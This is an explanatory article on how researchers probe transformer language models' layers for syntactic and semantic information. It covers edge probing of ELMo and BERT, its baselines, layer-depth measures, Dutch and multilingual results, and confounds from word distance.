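# Linguistic Information Across the Layers of Language Models, and How Probing for It Differs from Probing for Facts

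## Layers, contextual word vectors and the idea of a probe

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. To make a prediction, the network computes a vector for each word, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and revises it many times. Engineers don't assign meanings such as "noun" or "subject of the verb" to positions in the list, so researchers have to find out by experiment what the vectors contain.

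The literature uses "probing" for two different methods. To study what a model's vectors contain about a sentence's grammar and meaning, such as which noun a verb belongs to or what a pronoun refers to, researchers usually use a *linguistic probe*, a small model trained to predict a linguistic property from the vectors. To study which facts the model absorbed in training, such as where Dante was born, they usually use a *fact query*, a prompt with a gap that the language model itself has to fill. In its related-work section, *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes studies of linguistic knowledge in a network's internal representations from its own work on factual knowledge. A probe for grammar should do equally well on the false sentence "Dante was born in Paris" and on the true version, because their grammar is the same.

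### From a sentence to a stack of vectors

Almost all current language models build on the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A lookup table gives each token the same starting vector wherever it occurs. The original design also adds a signal for the token's position, because the later steps would otherwise ignore word order. This starting point is layer 0, and it contains no information yet about the neighbouring words.

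The vectors then pass through a series of layers, and each layer performs two operations. Self-attention computes, for every position, a weighted sum of information from the positions open to it, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. This is the only point at which one word's vector can pick up information from another word. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), write as

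$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at depth $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ the update that the layer computes. The vector keeps its length throughout, so an experimenter can stop at any depth and take out one vector per token. ("One vector per word" is a slight simplification, since rare words break into several tokens and probing studies have to map the pieces back onto words.)

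After the last layer comes the output head. It rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one column for each entry in the vocabulary, which yields one score per entry. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_L)\,W_U).$$

The number of layers varies widely between models. The 2017 translation model had six on its input side and six on its output side, with vectors of 512 numbers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights from November 2026, has 93, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Layer numbers are also becoming ambiguous. GLM-5.4, from the same month, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each token goes through 106 layer applications, and "layer 40" can mean two different vectors.

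### Context, and the direction it comes from

Older methods, such as GloVe, give each word one fixed vector. A *contextual representation* is the vector that a network computes for a word in a particular sentence, so it changes with the surrounding words. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with the word "play". The nearest neighbours of its GloVe vector include "playing", "game", "players" and "football", a mix of verbs and nouns that leans towards sport. The paper's own model, ELMo, computes a separate vector for each occurrence of the word. For "play" in a sentence about a baseball player's "spectacular play", the closest match in a reference corpus was in another sentence about sporting skill. For "play" in a sentence about an actress signing up for a Broadway play, it was in a sentence about actors and their roles.

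ELMo predates the use of transformers for this purpose. It is a recurrent model that processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. One half runs from left to right and predicts the next word, the other runs from right to left and predicts the previous word, and ELMo joins their outputs. ELMo stacks two such layers on a context-free layer 0, which it computes from the word's letters, so it produces three vectors per word.

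Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, wanted a transformer in which every layer uses the context on both sides of a word at once. Ordinary next-word training rules this out, because a word's identity would leak back to its own position through the neighbouring vectors and make the prediction trivial. They therefore selected 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to restore them from the rest. They replaced only 80% of the selected tokens with a special mask symbol, because that symbol never appears when people later use the model. They replaced another 10% with a random token and left the remaining 10% unchanged. BERT has a 12-layer version with 768 numbers per vector and a 24-layer version with 1,024. Models of this kind are called *masked*, encoder-only or bidirectional models.

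GPT, which OpenAI released in the same year, is a *left-to-right* model. Each position attends only to earlier positions, and the model is trained to predict the next token. In the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food", BERT's vector for "chef" can contain information about "was out of food", but GPT's cannot at any layer, because those words come later. GPT can represent the link between the two only at "was" or later. Direction also affects fact queries, because a masked model can fill a gap anywhere in a sentence, while a left-to-right model most naturally supplies the end. Jiang and colleagues restricted their experiments to masked models for that reason.

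Left-to-right models, including the GPT, Gemini, LLaMA and Mistral families (*The Life of a Token*, 2026), have since taken over text generation. Masked models keep a narrower role, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still recommends them where the output is a label, a span of text or a retrieval score. Research on grammar inside these networks has not made the same shift. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles that had appeared by the end of July 2025 and found that BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. Only 13% of the studies compare masked with left-to-right models. A claim from 2019 about what "language models" encode is therefore, more often than not, a claim about BERT, and we need to test whether it holds for a left-to-right model with several times as many layers.

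### What researchers look for

Linguists have annotated large collections of sentences by hand, and these annotations provide the correct labels for a probe. Five kinds of annotation recur in the probing literature. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) turned all five into labelling tasks with a common format, called edge probing.

Part of speech, the simplest, is the grammatical class of a single word. For example, "chef" is a noun and "went" is a verb. A constituent is a group of words that behaves as a unit, and its label gives its type. In the sentence about the chef, "the store" is a noun phrase inside the larger verb phrase "went to the store".

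A dependency tree has no such groups. It links each word directly to the word it depends on and names the relation, so "chef" attaches to "was" as its subject. John Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses this sentence to show why the tree matters. The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but it is the chef who is out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store", which is next to "was" in the sentence, is four links away (through "to", "went" and "chef"). Hewitt's structural probe looks for these tree distances in the geometry of the word vectors.

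Semantic roles and coreference belong more to meaning than to grammar. Semantic roles record who did what to whom. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the agent and John the patient, and they keep those roles in "John was pushed by Mary", although the grammatical subject has changed. Coreference is when two expressions refer to the same thing, such as "Obama" and "the former president" in a news story. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", an example from Tenney and colleagues, grammar allows "they" to refer to either the characters or the audiences, and only the meaning of the sentence favours the characters.

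Research on stored knowledge treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, which Jiang and colleagues write as $\langle x, r, y\rangle$, such as ⟨Dante, place of birth, Florence⟩. "Subject" here means the entity that the fact is about, so Dante is still the subject of the triple in "Florence is the birthplace of Dante". To query a model for the fact, an experimenter writes a template for the relation, "x was born in y", inserts the subject and leaves the object blank. A trained annotator can work out most linguistic labels from the sentence alone, whereas the missing object of a triple is not in the prompt, so a model that supplies it must draw on its training, whether it recalls the fact or makes a lucky guess.

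### Training a probe on frozen vectors

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard definition of a probe. A trained model $f$ produces vectors $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$ for an input $x$. The probe is a much smaller model $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$, such as part of speech. A researcher runs annotated sentences through $f$, trains $g$ to predict the annotations from the vectors at one layer, and measures its accuracy on held-out sentences. Repeating this at every layer shows how accurately the property can be predicted at each depth. Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Other groups soon applied it to recurrent translation systems and to vectors for whole sentences.

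Peters and colleagues ran an early probe on ELMo. It was a linear classifier, which can only weight the numbers in a vector and add them up. It identified parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text with 97.3% accuracy from the first layer and 96.8% from the second. To identify word senses, such as which meaning of "play" is in use, they looked for the most similar stored vector. The second layer did better on this task, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 69.0 against 67.4 for the first. Both gaps between layers are small, and always picking the first sense in the WordNet dictionary scored 65.9.

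While $g$ learns, $f$ stays frozen. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) explains that training adjusts the classifier and leaves the word vectors unchanged. Fine-tuning instead updates every parameter of the network on the labelled task, as Devlin and colleagues did to get BERT's best results. A fine-tuned network may become excellent at naming parts of speech, but the labels have reshaped its vectors, so its score cannot show whether the information was present after ordinary training on text. Freezing $f$ prevents this problem, but the probe still learns from the labels, and a powerful probe may work out or memorise answers that the vectors do not readily supply.

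*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) compared probing with fine-tuning on the task of classifying questions by type in seven languages. The study used Glot500, a 12-layer multilingual encoder, with probes on each frozen layer. In Korean the best probe scored 76.4 and the fine-tuned model 91.1, so fine-tuning added a good deal that the probes could not get from the frozen vectors. In English the best probe did better than the fine-tuned model, 97.3 to 91.8. A probe's score is hard to interpret without a simpler baseline to compare it with. In Arabic, a classifier that used only weighted word counts, with no neural network vectors, scored 97.4, while the best probe scored 85.7.

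Even a high score against a good comparison answers only a narrow question, which *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* words as "does my model encode X phenomenon in a manner extractable by my probe?" The score doesn't show whether the original model uses the information because, as Belinkov points out, the probe's training never involves the task the model performs. This criticism seems to have had an effect. Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of masked models in 2022 and 11 in 2023, and they connect the drop with Belinkov's article.

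Researchers can also read a hidden layer without labels or a trained probe by using the logit lens, or *output-head readout*. They apply the model's own output head to the vector from an intermediate layer, $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$, and see which token gets the highest probability. The results depend on the model. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the top token was often just the input token.

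## Labelling tasks that show what context adds to a word vector

A word's vector at layer 0 already predicts many of its labels. "Brand" is usually a noun and "Disney" usually names a company, so a probe that labels them correctly from contextual vectors may be using only the words themselves. Tenney and colleagues designed edge probing to measure how much context adds. They trained the same probe on contextual vectors and on context-free vectors for the same words, and took the gap between the two scores as the contribution of context. The context-free score is called the *lexical baseline*. The models they tested date from 2017 and 2018, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use the tasks.

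### How an edge probe works

Each item consists of a sentence, one or two marked spans (runs of consecutive words) and the correct labels. The name "edge" comes from graphs, where an edge is a line joining two points, as a dependency link joins two words.

For example, in the sentence "I eat strawberry ice cream", the first span is "eat" and the second is "strawberry ice cream". The task is to name the role that the second span plays in the eating. The correct label is A1, the code for the thing acted upon (A0 is the code for the one who acts). The frozen language model processes the whole sentence and produces five vectors, one per word. The probe receives only four, because "I" lies outside both spans.

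The probe first shrinks every vector $e_i$ to 256 numbers with a linear projection,

$$e_i^{(k)} = A^{(k)} e_i + b^{(k)}, \qquad k = 1, 2.$$

Each span has its own matrix $A^{(k)}$, so the probe can extract one kind of information from a verb and another from the verb's argument. Attention pooling then merges the vectors of a span into one. The probe computes a score for each token in the span, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and takes the weighted sum:

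$$a_i^{(k)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{att}^{(k)} e^{(k)}\big)_i, \qquad r^{(k)} = \sum_{i \in \text{span } k} a_i^{(k)} e_i^{(k)}.$$

For "strawberry ice cream" the probe could learn to put most of the weight on "cream", for example. The sum never extends beyond the span. Finally, the probe joins the two span vectors end to end and passes them through a two-layer neural network, which gives each possible label its own probability:

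$$P(\text{label}_\ell = 1) = \sigma\big(W\,\mathrm{MLP}([r^{(1)}, r^{(2)}]) + b\big)_\ell.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the probabilities are separate, each label is a yes-or-no question, and in the example the correct answer is yes for A1 and no for every other label. The score is the F1 over all these decisions pooled, $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of correct yeses, $FP$ the number of wrong yeses and $FN$ the number of missed yeses.

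The probe is informative about context because it receives only the vectors for the spans. In "Mary pushed John" and "John pushed Mary", the context-free vectors for "pushed" and "John" are identical, so a probe on layer 0 has to give John the same role in both. A probe on contextual vectors can tell the sentences apart only if the language model has already encoded some information about word order in the vectors for "pushed" or "John". The ice cream example is easier because ice cream gets eaten and doesn't eat, so a probe could predict A1 from the words alone. Subtracting the lexical baseline is meant to discount such predictions.

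### The tasks and the models

Five of the eight tasks use the annotations introduced earlier: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The sixth is to identify the type of a named entity, such as person or organisation. The seventh, semantic proto-roles, replaces the single role label with a list of finer properties. In "Mary pushed John", one question is whether the pusher is aware of pushing. This task has two datasets, SPR1 and SPR2. The eighth, relation classification, is to identify how two things in a sentence are connected in the world, for example as cause and effect.

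Coreference also has two datasets. OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, supplies ordinary cases such as "Disney" and "it". The Winograd-style set contains only grammatically ambiguous pronouns, such as the "they" in the sentence about characters and audiences. It has equal numbers of true and false pairs.

Tenney and colleagues compared ELMo, GPT and both sizes of BERT with CoVe, an older recurrent model trained to translate English into German. For the transformers, they gave the probe either the top layer joined to the context-free vector or a weighted sum of all layers, including layer 0, with weights the probe learned for each task. The weighted sum scored one to three points higher on average, which they attributed to useful information in the intermediate layers. Both inputs contain the context-free vector, so a contextual probe always has at least as much information as its lexical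 baseline.

### Scores with and without context

CoVe averaged 78.1 across the tasks, ELMo and GPT both 84.4, BERT-base 86.3 and BERT-large 87.3. The lexical baselines averaged between 69.1 and 75.4, so the words themselves account for much of every score. The table shows ELMo and BERT-large, both with the weighted sum of layers. The ELMo gains are as published and occasionally differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded scores beside them. The BERT-large gains are calculated by subtracting the scores shown.

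| Task | ELMo, words only | ELMo, with context | Gain | BERT-large, words only | BERT-large, with context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | +6.3 | 88.1 | 96.9 | +8.8 |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | +15.4 | 69.0 | 87.0 | +18.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | +13.6 | 80.2 | 95.4 | +15.2 |
| Entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | +3.5 | 91.8 | 96.5 | +4.7 |
| Semantic roles, core | 73.6 | 92.6 | +19.0 | 76.3 | 94.6 | +18.3 |
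| Semantic roles, non-core | 75.4 | 84.1 | +8.8 | 76.9 | 86.9 | +10.0 |
| Coreference, OntoNotes | 75.3 | 84.0 | +8.7 | 75.7 | 91.4 | +15.7 |
| Proto-roles, SPR1 | 80.1 | 84.8 | +4.7 | 79.6 | 85.8 | +6.2 |
| Proto-roles, SPR2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | +1.0 | 81.6 | 84.1 | +2.5 |
| Coreference, Winograd | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | 53.0 | 61.4 | +8.4 |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | +22.1 | 56.2 | 82.4 | +26.2 |

For ELMo, context helps a lot on the grammatical tasks and almost not at all on SPR2 and the Winograd pronouns. Tenney and colleagues concluded that ELMo's vectors encode syntax more than higher-level semantics. The small gains on parts of speech and entities are consistent with this conclusion, because vectors without context already score above 90 on both tasks. Context removes 66% of the remaining errors on parts of speech and 44% on entities, compared with about 6% on SPR2.

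Semantic roles allow a cleaner comparison because the lexical baselines for core and non-core roles are nearly equal. Context adds 19.0 points for core roles, such as agent and patient, which depend closely on grammar, and 8.8 points for non-core roles, such as purpose or cause, which depend more on meaning.

Still, some of the contrast may come from the sizes of the datasets. The probe was trained on about 204,000 labelled pairs for dependencies but only 4,900 for SPR2 and 1,800 for the Winograd pronouns. A probe trained on so few examples may miss information that the vectors contain.

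The contrast also weakens in BERT-large, which scored 91.4 on OntoNotes coreference, 7.4 points above ELMo. BERT-large's gain over its own lexical baseline on this task is about as large as its gain on dependencies. Its score of 61.4 on the Winograd pronouns is weaker evidence of progress, because individual runs landed either in the mid-50s or in the high 60s, and the confidence interval is about six points either way. "Syntax more than semantics" is a fair description of ELMo, but for BERT-large it holds for proto-roles and not for ordinary coreference.

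### Random weights and neighbouring words

A gain over the lexical baseline shows that information from other words has reached the vector, but not whether the model had to learn anything from text to put it there, or whether the information came from far away. Tenney and colleagues built two more baselines to address these questions, for ELMo only.

In the first, they kept ELMo's trained layer 0 and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, which mix the numbers in a vector without changing its length. These random layers have learned nothing about how words combine, but they still blend neighbouring words into each vector, and a trained probe can undo some of the blending. This version of ELMo did clearly better than the lexical baseline, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's total improvement.

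The second baseline dropped ELMo's upper layers altogether. The probe received context-free vectors, but its projection step now took in the words next to each position. With one neighbour on either side, it closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, averaged over the tasks, and with two neighbours 79%. On constituents the wider window matched ELMo. Most of what context adds to these tasks is therefore available within a word or two, where a nearby function word such as "the" or "to" often gives the answer away. (The window learns from the task's own labels, which ELMo never had, so the result doesn't prove that ELMo itself relies on neighbours.)

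The remaining gap is largest for coreference, non-core roles and proto-roles. ELMo adds less on these tasks, but a larger share of what it adds comes from distant words. Its use of distant words is also visible in dependency labelling, where its score is only seven points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words. The scores of the window and the random network drop quickly with distance.

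Relation classification seems to break the pattern, because it is a semantic task with the largest gain, +22.1. The words in the two spans give little evidence of the relation, so the baseline is low, but another word in the sentence often names it. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the word "caused" nearly determines the relation. When Tenney and colleagues gave the lexical probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it recovered more than 70% of the gain. Most of these items can therefore be solved from a vector that carries a trace of a word like "caused", without the model representing how the burst relates to the pressure.

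Repeated test items complicate all of these comparisons. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found that looking up the same words in the training data would answer 98% of the part-of-speech items in OntoNotes, 45% of the constituents and 32% of the semantic roles, but only 3% of the relations. They removed these items and compared BERT-base with a copy whose weights were all random. With a one-hidden-layer probe, BERT scored 83.0 on parts of speech against 28.0 for the random copy, and 80.3 on semantic roles against 51.1. Training therefore does help, and the repeated items had hidden some of its advantage. But the random copy also lacked BERT's trained word vectors, so part of the difference comes from the words themselves rather than from context. On the Winograd pronouns, a linear probe did no better with BERT (48.4)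 than with the random copy (49.7).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should run this kind of test routinely. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Similarly, the paper reports that a probe trained on a BERT with completely random weights can tell positive film reviews from negative ones with better-than-trivial accuracy. It recommends comparing a probe's result with that from the same network with random weights, rather than with chance, and reports that this eliminates some false discoveries and makes many other effects much smaller. The related concern that the probe itself learns the task requires different control experiments.

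### The same tasks on newer models

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, ran the eight tasks on BERT-base, the T5 encoder and Llama-3-8B. Llama is a left-to-right model, but they used a version adapted to attend in both directions. It has over seventy times as many parameters as BERT-base, yet it averaged 58.8 against BERT's 62.9. Llama scored slightly higher than BERT on constituents, dependencies and proto-roles, but much lower on coreference (80.2 against 89.1) and entities (69.6 against 85.9).

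The lower scores are not enough to conclude that larger models encode less. Zhou and colleagues used only the final layer and only the first token of each span, and the final layer of a model that predicts the next word may be a poor one to probe. They also averaged F1 over labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. This makes their scores much lower than the 2019 scores, and the two can't be compared. Without a lexical baseline, the scores also can't show how much context adds in Llama.

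Other evidence on size is mixed. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) found that larger models did not represent thematic roles, another term for semantic roles, any better across their hidden units. It used linear classifiers and notes that the information could be present in a non-linear form. Simpler features are easy to find in models of every size. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used a linear classifier to read inflection, such as tense and number, from every layer of 25 models. But the form of a word like "walked" mostly shows its inflection, so reading it requires little context.

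### Labelling a structure and finding it

Edge probing leaves out the hardest part of grammatical analysis, finding the spans, because the probe is given them. For dependencies, it gets a word and the word it depends on, and only has to name the relation. In the sentence about the chef, the probe would be given the pair "chef" and "was" and label it "subject", whereas a parser would first have to find that pair. BERT-large's 95.4 on dependencies therefore does not measure how well it parses, and Tenney and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with those of systems that find the spans themselves. They accepted this limit so they could study each phenomenon separately and on a common scale.

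A probe can also find the words that fill a semantic role. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) turned roles into questions such as "Who took a walk?" and trained a linear probe to mark where the answer starts and ends in the sentence. They built four left-to-right models, the largest with 57 million parameters outside its word vectors, and measured F1, the overlap between the marked words and the right ones. With its trained layers frozen, the largest model scored 44.7, compared with 26.1 for a copy with random layers and 65.8 after full fine-tuning.

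The word vectors at layer 0 were adjustable in both the frozen and the random version, so the 19-point difference comes from the trained layers, although adjusting the vectors may have helped those layers perform better. When Griffiths and Musolesi also fixed the word vectors and probed single layers with only 500 training examples, scores ranged from 10 to 26 across the four models.

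## Where in the network each kind of linguistic information appears

The highest edge-probing scores came from probes that read a weighted sum of all the layers, so they show how much context adds to a word's vector but not at which depth. An early hint that depth matters came from ELMo, whose first layer did slightly better on parts of speech and whose second did slightly better on word senses. Two layers are too few to show much of a pattern, but BERT-large has 24, plus layer 0, which is enough to test whether different kinds of linguistic information appear in a consistent order.

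Before neural networks took over, language software usually analysed text in stages. One program tagged the parts of speech, the next used the tags to build a parse tree, and later ones used the tree to find names, assign semantic roles and work out what the pronouns referred to. This sequence is known as the classical pipeline of natural language processing (NLP). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow it. BERT is trained without labels for any of these stages, so its training does not prescribe their order.

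### Two ways to assign a depth to a task

Both measures use the edge probe and keep BERT frozen. The first looks at how the probe mixes the layers. For each task $\tau$, the probe learns one number per layer, and softmax turns these numbers into weights. The probe then reads the weighted sum of the layers, up to an overall scaling factor:

$$s_\tau = \mathrm{softmax}(a_\tau), \qquad h_i = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)}.$$

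The *centre of gravity* is the average layer number under these weights:

$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}.$$

If a network has layers 0 to 3 with learned weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, its centre of gravity is $0 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.3 + 3 \times 0.4 = 2.0$.

The second measure, cumulative scoring, needs a whole series of probes. The first probe may read only layer 0, the next layers 0 and 1, the next layers 0 to 2, and so on up to the top. The gain at layer $\ell$ is the improvement in F1 when the probe gets access to that layer as well, and the *expected layer* is the average layer number weighted by the gains:

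$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell)}\big) - \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}.$$

Suppose the F1 scores in the small network are 60, 70, 76 and 80. The gains are then 10, 6 and 4, and the expected layer is $(1 \times 10 + 2 \times 6 + 3 \times 4)/20 = 1.7$.

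For the same task in the same network, half of the gain could come at layer 1 while layer 3 gets the largest weight. These results are compatible because the gains show where information first becomes available to the probe, while the weights show which layers a probe uses most when it has access to all of them.

The expected layer depends only on how the gains are distributed over the layers, not on their size. A task with scores of 90, 91, 91.6 and 92 also has an expected layer of 1.7, although context adds only two points. Small errors matter much more when the total gain is this small. If the last score were half a point too high, the expected layer would rise from 1.7 to 1.96 for this task, but only to 1.73 for the task that starts at 60. Part-of-speech tagging is closer to the task that starts at 90, because context-free vectors already score around 90 on it.

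### The order of tasks in BERT-large

Tenney and colleagues applied the measures to the eight edge-probing tasks. They found part-of-speech information lowest in the network, followed by parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. This order matches the classical pipeline, which the paper's title refers to.

The tasks also differ in how widely their information spreads. To measure this, Tenney and colleagues calculated how far the weights and gains for each task depart from an even spread over the layers. For the weights, the formula is

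$$K(s_\tau) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} \log\big((L+1)\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}\big),$$

which is zero if every layer has the same weight and grows as the weight gathers in a few layers. Syntactic tasks tended to have a recognisable region of the network, while the information for semantic tasks was spread over many layers.

An average depth is less informative when the information for a task is spread across many layers. If a probe gave equal weight to layers 0 to 24, its centre of gravity would be 12, the same as if all the information were in layer 12. For semantic roles or coreference, a high average is better read as a tendency towards the upper layers than as evidence that a module at that depth handles the task.

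The two measures also point to different layers. In BERT-large, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were largest mostly in layers 9 to 20. One likely reason is that many test items are easy. A little context is enough to show that "walk" is a noun in "a long walk", so the gain for such items appears in an early layer, even if later layers express the same information in a form the probe can use more easily. The measures therefore support claims about which tasks tend to come before others, but not claims like "BERT does syntax in layer 5", since the layer would change with the measure.

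### Single sentences that depart from the order

Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences through the network by comparing the probes' predictions at successive layers. One sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" is slang for "beat". From layer 2 or 3 onward, the semantic role probes labelled "toronto" as A1, the thing acted upon. The entity probes first labelled it as a geopolitical entity, such as a city or country, then switched over layers 3 to 7 to organisation, the label that fits a sports team. The probes therefore identified the role before the entity type in this sentence, although on average entity types are identified at earlier layers than roles.

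Tenney and colleagues concluded that high-level information can revise low-level decisions. That is a natural reading of the example, since anything that loses in the playoffs is probably a team, but the probes only show that one label became stable before another. The words "smoked" and "playoffs" could have changed the entity label without any contribution from the semantic role.

Their other example runs in the pipeline's order. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview that was critical", the part-of-speech probes moved from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity probes from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5, as if "China Today" were the name of a broadcaster. The role probes began to consider A0, the one who acts, only in layers 6 to 9. (The likelier reading is that China blacked out the interview on that day, so a later label is not always a better one.)

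The layers where a probe can find information may also differ from the layers where BERT relies on it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased linguistic properties from BERT's vectors and measured how much its word predictions worsened. When all the input words were visible, erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, although probes could easily read that information from every layer.

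### Dutch and multilingual versions of BERT

By 2020, a common summary of this research was that BERT's lower layers contain surface features, its middle layers syntax and its upper layers meaning. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, tested whether this pattern holds outside English. They probed two 12-layer BERT models: BERTje, trained on Dutch, and mBERT, trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, dependency labelling, named entities and coreference, all in Dutch.

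BERTje and mBERT both roughly kept the order reported for English. De Vries and colleagues tested parts of speech and dependencies on two datasets each, one from Wikipedia and one from news articles. The weight curves were mostly the same for both datasets, so the order is less likely to be an accident of one dataset. The depth varied more between the models, with mBERT's weights always peaking earlier than BERTje's on the same task.

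In both models the weights peaked in layers 5 to 9 and then declined. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the last layers have to turn general information back into specific words, because the model outputs a word. This could make properties such as part of speech harder to read from those layers.

To see what such averages hide, they trained a separate part-of-speech probe on each of the 13 sets of vectors in each model, counting layer 0. For 85% of the test tokens, all 26 probes were correct. On the remaining 1,720 tokens, accuracy changed across layers in different ways for different kinds of word. For closed classes, which rarely gain new members, such as determiners and pronouns, accuracy rose until about layer 6 and then stayed level. Among the open classes, nouns were easy to identify in early layers, accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer, and adjectives and adverbs became harder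 to identify in later layers.

Probes on successive layers sometimes labelled a word correctly, then wrongly, then correctly again. For example, the first probes on BERTje correctly labelled "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as an adjective, but those on layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 labelled it as a proper noun, and those on the last layers were right again. De Vries and colleagues point out that the word resembles a proper noun in meaning. With 26 separately trained probes, some of these switches will be chance errors, but the decline for adjectives and adverbs is more systematic.

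The expected layer cannot show this decline. A cumulative probe that reads layers 0 to 9 can still do well by using layer 6, even if layer 9 has lost the information. De Vries and colleagues found cases where adding a layer improved the cumulative probe, although a probe on that layer alone did worse than one on the previous layer. A new layer can evidently make some information easier to read and other information harder.

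The cumulative scores sometimes fell too, which should not happen if a probe can ignore a useless layer. De Vries and colleagues attribute the falls to overfitting, meaning that the probe had learned accidental details of its training data. A fall also distorts the expected layer. If the scores in the small network were 60, 70, 80 and 76, the expected layer would be $(10 + 20 - 12)/16 \approx 1.1$, compared with 1.5 if the last score had stayed at 80.

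### Distance between words as an alternative explanation

A pronoun may be a dozen words away from the name it refers to, while most names are only a word or two long. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will appear in deeper layers than named entities even if being a semantic task plays no role. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) tested this explanation on BERT-base in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*. They confirmed Tenney and colleagues' experimental findings but disputed the conclusion that BERT runs a pipeline.

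They defined *context length* as the distance from the start of the first span to the end of the last. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the dependency between "chef" and "was" has a context length of 6, since "chef" is the second word and "was" the eighth. For a task with one span, such as labeling named entities, context length depends only on the span's length. They trained each probe on all the data for its task, sorted the test items into ranges of context length (0 to 2, 3 to 5, and so on), and calculated an expected layer for each range.

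Longer distances raised the expected layer, most clearly for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. The mix of short and long items in a dataset can therefore change the order of two tasks. Suppose the expected layer is 3 for entities and 2 for dependencies on short items, and 5 and 4 on long ones. Dependencies come first at either length. But if the entity dataset has only short items and the dependency dataset only long ones, the averages are 3 for entities and 4 for dependencies, and entities seem to come first.

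Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal with real scores. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every length range, but a higher one in an artificially extreme comparison of entities of length 3 to 5 with dependencies of length 9 or more. The pair is an awkward example for the pipeline, however, because accounts of the original results differ on which comes first. The abstract of *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* puts parsing before named entities, while de Vries and colleagues summarise the same paper as finding entities before dependency parsing.

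For a fairer comparison, Slobodkin and colleagues gave both tasks the same distribution of context lengths. They took the difference between the expected layers of tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$ at each context length $c$, and averaged it using the lengths that occur in the data for $t_1$:

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \big[E_\Delta(c, t_2) - E_\Delta(c, t_1)\big]\, P(c \mid t_1).$$

The natural direct effect is the part of the difference in layers between two tasks that remains when context length is held equal. For one pair of tasks that had been almost tied, this correction changed the difference by 1.24 layers, making it more than 50 times larger. For another, it reduced the difference by 0.73 layers, or 86%, to about 0.12. It also reversed the order of the tasks in some pairs.

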